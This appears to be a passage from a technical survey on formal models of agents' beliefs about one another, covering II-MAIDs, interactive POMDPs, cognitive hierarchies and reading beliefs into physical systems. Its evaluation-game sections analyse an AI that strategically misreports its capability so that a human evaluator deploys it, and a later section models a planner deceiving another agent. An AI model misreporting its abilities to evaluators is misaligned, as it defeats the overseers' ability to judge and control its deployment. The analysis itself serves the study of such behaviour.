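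But the AI believes that the human believes the game is the capability test, where deploying is worth 0.4 to her and tossing a coin only 0.2. So it expects her to act against her own interests, and nothing in its beliefs explains why she would. The equilibrium violates *common knowledge of rationality*, the assumption that all agents respond optimally to their beliefs, that everyone knows this, and so on.

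If the imaginary human ignores the report, the AI considers every reporting policy equally good. The real human's best policy is to deploy only after a true report, whatever the AI does. Any AI policy, including always lying, is therefore part of some equilibrium, so we can't use the equilibrium concept to predict what the AI will report.

Economists had already criticised the concept for a different reason. In a Nash equilibrium without a common prior, players are right about one another's strategies but disagree about the odds of chance events. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, argue that players who learned each other's strategies from repeated play would usually have learned those odds too.

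Their alternative is *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is optimal given beliefs that are consistent with everything the player observes. If players see all the actions and chance events after each round, the self-confirming equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria with a common prior. False beliefs can last only if players see less. In one of the paper's examples, a player who is sometimes timid and sometimes brave can go in or stay out. Staying out yields 0. When she is timid, going in yields 2 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 0.5. But if she believes that going in always yields −1 when she is timid, she stays out at those times and never discovers her mistake.

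A Nash equilibrium without a common prior can survive in the same way. But many non-Nash outcomes survive too, so learning gives no reason to single out the Nash equilibria. Nyarko's *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors* (1998) similarly shows that in infinitely repeated games, under certain conditions on the players' initial beliefs, their beliefs approach equilibria that may be only "subjective".

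In the evaluation game, the AI expects the human to deploy it every time, but she refuses one time in ten. If they played repeatedly and the AI could see her decisions, it would eventually correct this mistake. The example therefore makes most sense as a single encounter, in which neither side has had the chance to learn the other's policy.

Dekel and colleagues accept that some situations call for different priors. They also allow that players might reach a Nash equilibrium by thinking instead of learning, but doubt that this would work when there are several equilibria. The capability test has at least two. In one, the AI always says "low" and the human deploys only after "low". In the other, "high" replaces "low" throughout. Lying carries no penalty in itself, so either word could be the one the human rewards, and the AI can't work out which by deliberation alone.

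Antos and Pfeffer note in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* that a faithful model sometimes has to abandon the common prior, but that doing so makes equilibria even harder to compute.

### Solving from the bottom up

Foxabbott and colleagues replace Nash equilibrium with a version of the fixed-depth reasoning from the coin-naming game. A *depth-0* subjective MAID belongs to one agent and fixes the policies of all the others. The other agents have no beliefs and can't adapt, so they are part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary decision problem. Agents in a depth-1 model have beliefs about depth-0 models, and agents in a depth-k model have beliefs about models of depth k − 1 or less.

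The *recursive best response* reduces the depth one level at a time:

1. Take each agent whose beliefs concern only depth-0 models. Find its best action at each of its last decisions, then work backwards to the earlier ones.
2. Write the resulting policy into the diagram and delete the agent's beliefs. The model is now one level shallower.
3. Repeat until every agent in the objective model has a policy.

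The paper applies this to a depth-3 version of the evaluation game. It also assumes that the AI thinks the human expects it to tell the truth, perhaps because she doesn't see it as an agent that pursues its own interests.

| Pass | Who chooses | What that agent expects | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the human as the AI imagines her, in the capability test | the AI tells the truth | deploy only after "low" |
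| 2 | the AI, in the capability test | the human deploys only after "low" | always report "low" |
| 3 | the real human, in the honesty test | the AI always reports "low" | deploy only if the report is true |

In the first pass, a "low" report means low capability, so deploying is worth 1, and a "high" report means deploying is worth −5. In the second, the AI gets 1 for "low" and −1 for "high". As described earlier, the human then deploys the AI 90 per cent of the time.

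Each diagram in this version stores its own policies, so the imaginary human can act differently from the real one even if they see the same things. This also corrects the fault in the infinite version, because Bob can now predict "heads" from the Ann he imagines while the real Ann says "tails".

The human's insight into the AI matters little in the third pass. She sees both the capability and the report, so it is best for her to deploy only after a true report, whatever she expects the AI to say. Her second-order belief would matter if she had to give up some utility to see the capability. A check would be worth nothing to her if she expected a true report. But she expects the AI to report "low" every time, so she can expect 0.4 from deploying without a check and 0.9 with one, which makes a check worth up to 0.5 to her.

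### How much depends on the bottom level

The modeller chooses which policy the imaginary human expects, and this choice can reverse the prediction. The rows below use the paper's payoffs, but only the first case comes from the paper.

| The imaginary human expects the AI to | She deploys | So the AI reports | The real human deploys | AI's real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | after "low" | always "low" | 90% of the time | 0.8 |
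| report the opposite of the truth | after "high" | always "high" | 10% of the time | −0.8 |
| report at random | always | anything | between never and always | −1 to 1 |

In the last row, the AI thinks that the human will deploy it whatever it says, so all its policies tie and the procedure needs a rule for breaking ties. The truthful assumption is the most natural of the three, because people normally take words like "low" literally. But this is a judgement about how people read reports, and it doesn't follow from the procedure.

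A recursive best response isn't guaranteed to respect common knowledge of rationality, although Foxabbott and colleagues claim that it is. Every agent with beliefs responds optimally to them, but the agents at the bottom of the recursion have fixed policies, which need not be optimal. In the depth-3 game, the AI believes that the human expects even a highly capable AI to be honest. Once she trusts its reports, a highly capable AI would earn −1 in the capability test by telling the truth and 1 by lying, so the AI believes that the human doesn't regard it as rational. The agents assume rationality for only a few levels, as people probably do too, whereas common knowledge requires it at every level.

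### What the agents cannot believe

An II-MAID allows agents to be badly wrong about the game, but their beliefs range only over the subjective MAIDs that the modeller lists, and no agent can come to suspect that the truth lies outside that list. The formalism also provides no way to determine what should be on the list. In the evaluation game, for example, the modeller stipulates that the AI has the capability test in mind. Applying the model to a real system would require evidence of the system's diagram, and Foxabbott and colleagues leave such applications to future work.

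The coherence condition also rules out an agent's doubt about its own beliefs. The AI may be unsure whether it faces an honesty test or a capability test, but it can't be unsure which of the two it believes it faces. The infinite version therefore can't represent a person who wonders whether they really trust a colleague. The finite version doesn't represent an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs at all, because an agent's model gives beliefs only to the other agents.

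The recursive procedure needs a further assumption, which the paper calls *open-mindedness*. If an agent could encounter an information set in a given model, it must give positive probability to some model in which it could encounter the same set. Suppose the real evaluation also let the AI decline to report, an option the AI had never considered. The three options would form an information set that none of its models contained, and the procedure would have nothing to maximise. Under open-mindedness, an agent can still misjudge what the others see and want, but it can't face a choice that is missing from all its models.

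Open-mindedness still isn't quite enough, because it requires an observation to be a possible value in some model but not to have positive probability there. If the imaginary human expected the AI to say "low" every time, a "high" report would have probability zero in her model. Since she doesn't see the capability, she then couldn't calculate the value of deploying. Conditioning has the same problem when Ann opens the box and sees tails.

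There is also a flaw in the printed formula for the best action, which weights each model by the agent's initial confidence in it and ignores what the observation says about which model is right. Say Ann gives 0.6 to a model in which the coin shows heads and she hears a scrape one time in a hundred, and 0.4 to a model in which it shows tails and she hears one half the time. After a scrape, conditioning gives tails a probability of

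(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

but the formula keeps heads at 0.6 and has her say "heads". The repair is easy: multiply each weight by the probability of the observation in that model. It makes no difference in the evaluation game, where everyone is certain of a single model.

Because information sets depend on comparing observations across diagrams, the modeller must also describe what an agent sees in the same terms in every diagram. This restricts one of the uses Foxabbott and colleagues hope for, eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to report what it knows), because the human and the AI may not share the same concepts.

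An II-MAID has no overall graph. Each MAID inside it shows what depends on what within one version of the game, but no arrows run from a variable in the AI's diagram to a decision in the human's. A modeller can find out whether some detail of the AI's mistake affects what the human should do only by changing the detail and solving the model again. Gal and Pfeffer's networks do have an overall graph, and in them an agent's view of another can depend on events during play, whereas the beliefs in an II-MAID are fixed at the start. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* proposes another model, the *causal Bayesian game*, for uncertainty about a game's causal structure.

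## Planning with a nested model of the other agent

The agents in an II-MAID start with beliefs about one another and keep them until the game ends. In a longer interaction, Ann should revise her model of Bob after each of his actions. Bob is learning too, so her model has to include his changing beliefs. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built planning models for this situation that take the standpoint of a single agent deciding what to do next.

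### Planning with a hidden state

For one agent alone, the standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, which the agent cannot see directly
- a set of actions
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′
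- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent keeps a *belief* b, a probability distribution over the states, and updates it after every action and observation.

In the usual example, Ann faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns her 10, opening the door to the tiger costs her 100, and listening costs 1. When she listens, she hears a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in each side and hears a growl from the left:

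(0.5 × 0.85, 0.5 × 0.15) = (0.425, 0.075) → (0.85, 0.15)

If she has one action left and gives probability p to the tiger being on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p). This beats the −1 for listening only if p is above 0.9, so 0.85 isn't enough. With more actions left, she has to consider what she might learn, and the value of a belief becomes

U(b) = max over a of { R(b, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) · U(b′) }

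Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, b′ is her belief after observing o, and γ discounts later rewards. The solution is a policy that gives an action for each belief.

### A state that includes the other agent

In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended this to several agents with the *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP). Its states are pairs (s, m), where s is a state of the physical world and m is a model of the other agent. Ann's belief is a distribution over these pairs, so she can be unsure about both the tiger and Bob, and can think the two are correlated.

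An intentional model of Bob contains his current belief and his *frame*, which consists of his actions, transition function, observations, observation function, rewards and optimality criterion. Such a model is a planning problem with Bob as the planner. A subintentional model, as before, contains only a rule that maps his past observations to probabilities over his actions.

In the coin story, Bob's interactive state pairs "tails" with a model of Ann in which she is certain of heads. This representation doesn't require a common prior, and Ann's own planning problem need not include a state in which the coin shows tails.

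Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that agents cannot directly observe or manipulate each other's models. Ann can therefore change Bob's beliefs only by changing what he observes.

Since Bob's belief may be about Ann, the recursive definition needs a base level. A *level-0* agent has beliefs only about the physical state and solves an ordinary POMDP in which it treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. Subintentional models are allowed at every level above 0.

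### Two rounds with the tiger

Suppose that Ann and Bob both face the doors. Ann hears growls correctly 65 per cent of the time, and Bob 95 per cent. Ann can also hear the creak of a door that Bob opens. Each collects the rewards for their own actions. When either opens a door, the tiger stays where it is with probability 0.95 and otherwise changes sides. *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, by Doshi, Zeng and Chen, uses the same numbers, except that its creaks are 95 per cent reliable. Here they are perfectly reliable, to shorten the arithmetic.

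Each agent has three actions to take. Ann starts with a credence of 0.5 in each side. She considers two level-0 models of Bob equally likely: one in which his credence in "left" is 0.9, and one in which it is 0.1. She listens first, and then revises her belief in four steps:

1. **Predict Bob's action.** Ann solves each model. At a credence of exactly 0.9, opening the right-hand door and listening have the same immediate value, but listening also brings information. So Bob listens, and by symmetry he does so at 0.1 too.
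2. **Predict what Bob observes.** If the tiger is on the left, he hears a growl from the left with probability 0.95. If it is on the right, he does so with probability 0.05.
3. **Update Bob's belief inside her own.** If he started at 0.9 and heard the left, for example, his credence in "left" is now (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.994. Each model splits in two in this way, so Ann now has four.
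4. **Reweight by her own observation.** Ann herself heard a growl from the left. She multiplies the probability of every pair with the tiger on the left by 0.65 and of every other pair by 0.35, and rescales.

Her new belief covers eight pairs:

| Bob's credence in "left" | How he reached it | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 | started at 0.9, heard left | 0.309 | 0.009 |
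| 0.679 | started at 0.1, heard left | 0.309 | 0.009 |
| 0.321 | started at 0.9, heard right | 0.016 | 0.166 |
| 0.006 | started at 0.1, heard right | 0.016 | 0.166 |

In the second round, Bob opens the right-hand door if his credence is 0.994, opens the left-hand door if it is 0.006, and otherwise listens. Ann listens again and hears the right-hand door creak. Only the first row fits, so the tiger was on the left with probability 0.309 / (0.309 + 0.009) ≈ 0.97. Ann allows for the chance that the tiger has since moved, which leaves her credence in "left" at about 0.925. If she also hears a growl from the left, her credence rises to 0.96 and she opens the right-hand door. If the growl comes from the right, her credence falls to 0.87 and she listens.

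Doshi and colleagues report the same pattern, in which the agent with poor hearing opens the same door as the other agent only if its own evidence agrees. They also find that an agent that learns nothing from growls follows the other blindly. In the simplified version here, such an agent would have a credence of about 0.905 after the creak, just above the threshold. A planner that treated Bob's actions as random noise would learn nothing about the tiger's location from the creak.

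In general, if Ann takes action a_i and observes o_i, her new belief is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ_{s,m} b(s, m) Σ_{a_j} Pr(a_j | m) · T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) · O_i(o_i | s′, a_i, a_j) · Σ_{o_j} O_j(o_j | s′, a_i, a_j) · [m updates to m′]

The subscript j marks Bob's actions and observations. The bracket is 1 if action a_j and observation o_j turn model m into m′, and 0 otherwise. If m is an interactive POMDP, computing the bracket requires the same kind of calculation for Bob's model of Ann, and so on down to level 0.

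### Leading and deceiving

Ann can follow Bob with one level of nesting. Bob needs a second level to lead her deliberately, because he has to predict that she will react to what he does.

Doshi and colleagues use this to construct an example of deception. Bob is now 99 per cent sure that the tiger is on the right, the tiger never moves, and Ann's reward is subtracted from Bob's. He expects her to listen first and then open whichever door he opened last. He can mislead her by opening the right-hand door, for an expected reward of −97.9. Ann then opens it too, while he opens the left-hand door for an expected reward of 107.8. His expected total over the two rounds is 9.9.

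But he can also expect 9.9 from being honest. If he opens the left-hand door at once, he expects 9.9 in the first round and zero in the second, where they both open the same door and their rewards cancel out. Deception and honesty are therefore equally good here, and any discount on later rewards would make honesty better. The example still shows that a level-2 planner can find a plan whose first move makes sense only because of its effect on another agent's beliefs, which a level-0 planner cannot represent.

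### The same problem as a diagram

An *interactive dynamic influence diagram* (I-DID) represents an interactive POMDP as a graph, in the same way that an ordinary influence diagram repeated over several time steps represents a POMDP. Polich and Gmytrasiewicz introduced these diagrams, and Doshi and colleagues worked out how to build them from standard parts. They add three elements to an influence diagram drawn from Ann's standpoint:

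- The *model node*, drawn as a hexagon, contains Ann's candidate models of Bob. Each may be another interactive diagram, an ordinary influence diagram or a fixed distribution over actions.
- The *policy link*, a dashed arrow, runs from the model node to a chance variable for Bob's action.
- The *model update link*, a dotted arrow, runs from the model node at one time step to the model node at the next.

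The algorithm solves the diagram starting with the level-0 models. It turns each solved decision into a chance variable that divides the probability equally among the best actions. A variable called Mod then selects which of these chance variables supplies the prediction of Bob's action, much as in Gal and Pfeffer's networks. Doshi and colleagues describe a diagram for a single time step as a network of that kind, with one decision in each block. The algorithm expands the update link into ordinary variables for what Bob does and observes, which leaves a single-agent problem that existing software can solve.

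Gal and Pfeffer solve for an equilibrium of a game played once, whereas an I-DID gives Ann's best response to her own beliefs over many steps. If there are several equilibria, Ann can't tell from them alone which one Bob will follow, and he may not follow any. The drawback of an I-DID is that Ann must start with the right beliefs about Bob.

Drawing the variables separately can also greatly reduce computation. In one example, two players, Ann and Bob, decide whether to contribute to a public pot. Ann's private pot has 6 possible values and the public pot has 11, giving 66 joint states. The transition table of the interactive POMDP would need 66² × 2 × 2 = 17,424 entries. But Bob's action doesn't affect Ann's private pot, and her private pot doesn't affect the public one, so the diagram needs only two tables with at most 556 entries in total. On a reduced version of the problem, the diagram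 took 0.5 seconds to solve and the interactive POMDP took 12.2. In a shopping example with a single state variable, the diagram took 0.2 seconds and the interactive POMDP took 0.4, a difference Doshi and colleagues attribute to more efficient code.

### Too many models of Bob

Ann's two models of Bob became four after one round. In general, each model can produce a new one for every combination of a best action and an observation, so after t steps there may be as many as

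|M| · (|A_j| · |Ω_j|)^t

models, where |M| is the initial number and |A_j| and |Ω_j| are the numbers of Bob's actions and observations. In the tiger problem Bob has three actions and, at level 0, two observations. Fifty models could therefore become 10,800 after three steps. If each model has a single best action, there would be at most 400, which is still exponential growth. Nesting multiplies the work again, because each model of Bob may contain many models of Ann. With M models at every level, solving a level-l problem means solving on the order of M^l single-agent problems.

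*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes the nesting as a third "curse", which worsens the two that POMDPs already have: many states and long histories. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces the full belief with random samples at every level of nesting. Sampling makes beliefs easier to handle but doesn't reduce the number of policies to compare.

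*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) reduces the number of models by merging them. Two models of Bob are *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same solution, and so predict the same behaviour for the rest of the problem. Ann can keep one of them and give it their combined probability. Zeng and Doshi prove that this leaves the solution of her diagram unchanged, since Bob's beliefs affect her only through his actions. With one step left in the tiger problem, Bob's possible credences from 0 to 1 fall into three classes, in which he opens the left door, listens or opens the right door.

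To avoid generating models only to delete them, Zeng and Doshi first merge the solutions into a graph of Bob's possible future behaviour. They update a model only if the result would lead to a part of the graph that no earlier update has reached. Otherwise, they transfer its probability to the equivalent model. To save more time, they solve only some of the initial models and reuse those solutions for models with nearby beliefs, though this reuse can introduce errors.

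A coarser method, *action equivalence*, merges all the models that predict the same action at the current step, even if their later predictions differ. There are then never more groups than Bob has actions. But the merging usually makes the solution approximate, and Ann may expect a sequence of actions that none of the original models would produce.

The table gives some of the running times that Zeng and Doshi report. They chose the settings of the two approximate methods so that the solutions were of similar quality.

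| Problem | Steps | No merging | Exact merging | Selective updating, approximate | Action equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, level 1 | 4 | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.13 s | 0.42 s |
| Tiger, level 1 | 14 | out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min 6 s | 15 min 15 s |
| Tiger, level 2 | 3 | 3 min 24 s | 11 s | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Tiger, level 2 | 10 | out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 27 min 36 s | 16 min 54 s |
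| Machine maintenance, level 2 | 4 | 5 min 12 s | 1.1 s | 0.33 s | 0.58 s |

Exact merging was between 12 and about 280 times faster on the problems that both exact methods could finish. These problems are very small, with two or three physical states, and the savings depend on how many models predict the same behaviour. In a simulated pursuit of a fugitive on a three-by-three grid, 30 models of the fugitive reduced only to 16 distinct behaviours.

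Merging also discards information. Once Ann has merged a model in which Bob is 95 per cent sure with one in which he is 99 per cent sure, she can still predict what he will do, but can't tell which level of confidence he has. This loss doesn't affect a planner whose rewards depend only on actions and physical states, but it would matter if Ann wanted to explain Bob's behaviour or later discovered that his rewards had changed.

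### What the levels exclude

An agent at level l can have beliefs only about agents at level l − 1 or below. Ann therefore can't consider that Bob might reason as deeply as she does, or more deeply, however strongly his behaviour suggests it. Her policy is optimal under her model, but if Bob reasons a level deeper than she does, her predictions may be systematically wrong. A later section covers agents that model their equals.

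The level-0 assumptions are also arbitrary. Somebody has to specify what a level-0 Bob believes about the noise in his environment, and his predicted behaviour affects every level above. Recursive best response in II-MAIDs has the same weakness.

Even at the right level, Ann can learn only which of her candidate models fits best. *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* (2022) points out that existing work relies on predefined models, which produce a narrow range of behaviour. It proposes generating new behaviours for the other agent, and *Variational Auto-encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2024) does this with a neural network. A wider range makes it more likely that a model in the model node resembles Bob, but also brings back the problem of having too many models.

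### Thinking in steps

A simpler approach, *level-k reasoning*, drops the hidden physical state and keeps the levels. It is the fixed-depth method from the coin-naming game. Level 0 is the simple guess at the bottom, and a level-k player gives the best response to players of level k − 1. Suppose that a level-0 Ann names the side she last saw and a level-0 Bob leaves the coin alone. A level-2 Ann who last saw heads expects a level-1 Bob to have turned the coin, so she says "tails".

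The level-2 Ann is certain that Bob is at level 1, which is odd if some people don't think ahead at all. In the *cognitive hierarchy* of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of the population at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where λ is the average level. Their average of about 1.5 for human players, mentioned earlier, would put 22 per cent of people at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2 and 19 per cent higher up.

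A level-2 Ann considers only levels 0 and 1, so she rescales the first two shares to add up to 1. With λ = 1.5, she gives probability 0.4 to Bob being at level 0 and 0.6 to his being at level 1, so she says "tails". With λ = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44. Bob is then more likely than not to have left the coin alone, so she says "heads", whereas under level-k reasoning she would say "tails" for any λ. In both theories, though, she assumes that nobody else thinks as far ahead as she does.

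Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, turn the cognitive hierarchy into a method for planning over time. The modelling agent treats λ as unknown and starts with a Gamma distribution over it, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. After m rounds in which the opponent played at levels k₁, ..., k_m, the new estimate is

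λ = (a + k₁ + ... + k_m) / (b + m)

If Ann starts with a = 3 and b = 2, her first estimate is 1.5. If Bob then plays at levels 1, 0, 1 and 1, it falls to 6/6 = 1. The formula weights old and new rounds equally, so her estimate will lag if Bob starts to think further ahead.

The formula also requires the level at which Bob played, and his action may not reveal it. In the coin-naming game, a level-1 Bob and a level-2 Bob both turn the coin.

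Ann can choose her action by responding to a single level or to the mixture. The first is an ordinary planning problem with a visible state, but the second is a POMDP because Bob's level is hidden, and no algorithm solves every POMDP over an unlimited horizon. Zhu and colleagues therefore use an approximation called QMDP. Ann works out how good each action would be if she knew Bob's level, then averages the results using her probabilities for the levels. This keeps the problem computable, but it assumes in effect that she will know his level after her next move, so she never acts in order to find it out.

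Zhu and colleagues describe their framework as, to some extent, an interactive POMDP that avoids the computational problems. They leave experiments to later work, so its accuracy is unknown. The framework also can't represent much of what an interactive POMDP can. All the agents see the true state of the environment, and every policy in the hierarchy is a function of that state. Bob therefore can't attribute to Ann a false belief about the coin, though Ann can still misjudge how far ahead he thinks.

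## Reading beliefs into a system's internal states

A planner in the last section may be unsure what Bob believes, but its model assumes that he has beliefs. The camera wired to a lamp is a harder case because the lamp keeps glowing after Bob covers the lens and turns the coin, and an observer has to decide whether that glow is a false belief. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposes a test for an observer who knows how a device works inside. The observer may read the device's physical states as beliefs if, whenever the state changes, the belief changes as Bayes' theorem requires.

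### The consistency equation

The physical part of the account is a *machine*. It has a set of states, a set of inputs and an update rule γ(y′ | y, s), which is the probability that input s takes it from state y to state y′. An observer could in principle measure all of this. The observer then adds three things:

- a hidden variable, which is what the supposed beliefs are about
- an *interpretation map* ψ, which gives each state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over the values h of the hidden variable
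- an *attributed model* φ(s | h), the probability of receiving input s when the hidden variable has the value h.

In the simplest case the hidden variable never changes. The reading is consistent if, for every h and every transition that can occur,

ψ(h | y) · φ(s | h) = ψ_S(s | y) · ψ(h | y′)

where ψ_S(s | y) = Σ_h ψ(h | y) · φ(s | h).

The left side is the belief in h before the input, multiplied by the probability of the input given h. On the right side, ψ_S(s | y) is the machine's probability for the input before it arrived, under this interpretation, and ψ(h | y′) is the belief that the observer assigns to the new state. Dividing both sides by ψ_S(s | y) gives Bayes' theorem. The machine only has to enter a state to which the observer has assigned the right belief, and needn't do the calculation itself.

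If ψ_S(s | y) is zero, both sides are zero and any new belief satisfies the equation. Virgo and colleagues call such an input *subjectively impossible*. Conditioning also broke down when Ann opened the box and saw tails, which she had given probability zero, but here the test becomes more lenient because the equation doesn't constrain the new belief.

The real environment doesn't appear in the equation. A machine can therefore pass the test with a model that is wrong about the world.

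### A counter and a coin

One of the paper's examples is a machine that counts heads and tails. Its state is a pair (i, j), and both counts start at 1. A head adds one to i and a tail adds one to j. The observer takes the hidden variable to be the coin's bias h, its probability of landing heads. The observer attaches a *Beta distribution* over h to the state (i, j). Its density is proportional to h^(i−1) · (1−h)^(j−1), and its mean is i/(i + j).

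After one head the machine is in state (2, 1). The density is 2h and the mean is 2/3. Then comes a tail:

1. Multiply the density by the probability of a tail, which gives 2h(1−h).
2. Add this up over all biases (with an integral, since h is continuous). The total is 1/3, which is ψ_S, the probability that the machine gave to a tail.
3. Divide by 1/3 to get 6h(1−h).

This is exactly the Beta distribution for the machine's new state, (2, 2), and has mean 1/2. The same check works from every other state.

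But the observer could also add a fixed amount to each count before reading off the distribution. A head still raises the first number by one and a tail still raises the second by one, so the equation still holds.

| Reading | Mean bias at (2, 1) | Mean bias at (2, 2), after a tail |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as they stand | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1/2 |
| 10 added to both | 12/23 ≈ 0.52 | 1/2 |
| 9 added to heads only | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | 11/13 ≈ 0.85 |

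An observer can interpret state (2, 1) as a belief that the coin is nearly fair, heavily biased, or something in between. The observer can choose any starting distribution for (1, 1) and use Bayes' theorem to determine the distributions for the other states, because the counts contain all the information the tosses provide about the bias.

The choice of hidden variable can also vary. Virgo and colleagues give another reading in which the coin is one of two kinds, landing heads either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time. The belief then depends only on the difference k = i − j, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 3^k/(1 + 3^k). (The paper's printed formulas for the Beta model and for this reading contain slips. The versions used here satisfy the equation.) On this reading, the states (2, 1) and (102, 101) express the same belief, a probability of 3/4 that the coin favours heads, whereas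 under the Beta model their means are 0.67 and 0.50.

So the machine's dynamics don't determine what it believes. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, might do so.

### Hidden states that change

For a coin that somebody may turn over, the observer needs a model of how the hidden state moves as well as of what it causes. Let κ(h′, s | h) be the probability that the hidden state goes from h to h′ and produces input s. Tracking such a state is called *filtering*, and the equation becomes

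Σ_h ψ(h | y) · κ(h′, s | h) = ψ_S(s | y) · ψ(h′ | y′)

where ψ_S(s | y) is now the left-hand side added up over all h′.

The lamp's inputs are "heads", "tails" and "covered", and "covered" does not change its state. Suppose the observer interprets the lamp as certain of heads when it is lit and certain of tails when it is unlit.

If the attributed model gives the coin a 10 per cent chance of turning over at every step, whether or not the lens is covered, a Bayesian who had been certain of heads would be only 90 per cent sure after one covered step. This reading fails because the lamp is still glowing, which stands for certainty. The reading passes if the model instead allows the coin to turn only when the camera sees the result. The observer may therefore say that the lamp falsely believes "heads" after Bob's trick, but has to add that the lamp assumes nobody turns coins behind a covered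 lens, an assumption much like Ann's when she left the room.

### Attributing goals as well

The counter and the lamp take no actions on the strength of their beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give the machine outputs and let the observer choose a POMDP (the planning problem with a hidden state from the last section) for it to be solving. The machine's beliefs about the hidden state must pass the filtering test, with its outputs as the actions. Its output ω(y) in each state must also be the best action for the belief attached to that state:

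ω(y) = π*(ψ(y))

where π* is the optimal policy. The rewards belong to the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

A hypothetical box listens at the tiger's doors and keeps a score, the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right. It opens the right-hand door at 2 and the left-hand door at −2, and opening either door ends the game. If the box hears growls with the 85 per cent accuracy of the single-agent tiger problem, a score of 1 corresponds to a credence of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and a score of 2 to a credence of 0.97. With that problem's rewards, losing a fifth of their value at each step, it is optimal to listen until the score reaches 2 or −2 and then open a door as the box does, so the box passes the test.

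The box also passes if the observer says it hears correctly only 75 per cent of the time and loses 20 to the tiger instead of 100. A score of 2 then represents a credence of 0.9, which is enough at these lower stakes. Even an observer who knows exactly how the box works cannot tell from that which of these descriptions is right.

Biehl and Virgo base their example on a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The belief updates are correct, but the printed outputs aren't optimal for the printed rewards, presumably because of a misprint. The definition doesn't depend on the example, since the standard solution of any POMDP is a machine whose states are the beliefs.

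A machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as having states that influence the hidden variable, and Biehl and Virgo accept that such "actions" exist only in the interpretation. Unlike Dennett's intentional stance, their test doesn't depend on successful prediction, and unlike the test of Kenton and colleagues, it doesn't depend on how the system came to be. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) belongs to the same research programme but ignores internal states and interprets only a system's visible behaviour.

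The definitions allow the hidden variable to be another machine's state. If one map takes Ann's state to a distribution over Bob's states, and a second takes each of Bob's states to a belief about the coin, the observer can attribute a second-order belief to Ann. But the observer chooses both maps, so two observers could agree about Ann's view of Bob's physical state and still disagree about what she thinks he believes, because they use different second maps.

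### What a successful controller has to contain

Engineers reached a similar question by studying regulation and control. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Control theorists later developed the *internal model principle*, which states that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that copes with a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines how this kind of model relates to a Bayesian one.

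In control theory, when neither system has inputs, M models X if there is a function μ from the states of X onto the states of M that keeps the two in step:

μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x)

Suppose the weather outside a room goes through four phases in order, cooling the room in phases 1 and 3 and warming it in phases 2 and 4. A controller resets itself if the temperature drifts, but once it is synchronized with the weather, it alternates between heating and cooling. Here μ maps phases 1 and 3 to "heat" and phases 2 and 4 to "cool".

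Baltieri and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the principle:

1. The environment acts on the *plant* (the thing under control, such as the room), and nothing acts on the environment.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's state changes in a way that doesn't depend on the plant.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

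They prove from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The traditional conclusion, that the controller models the environment, also requires the fourth assumption, which they find hard to motivate. The third assumption is also strong, because it excludes any controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within its target range.

They then run μ backwards. If the controller is in the state "heat", the weather must be in phase 1 or 3, and the observer can read this set as the controller's belief. The belief is *possibilistic*, meaning it lists possibilities without giving their probabilities. When the controller switches to "cool", the set correctly becomes {2, 4}. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every control-theoretic model between systems without inputs yields a consistent filtering interpretation in this way.

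The resulting beliefs are very limited. Observations never affect them, and two different beliefs never overlap, so no state of the controller could represent "phase 1 or 2". The beliefs partition the possibilities as an S5 agent's arrows partition the worlds. While the two systems stay synchronized, the set of phases in a belief always includes the true one, so this sort of model cannot represent a false belief.

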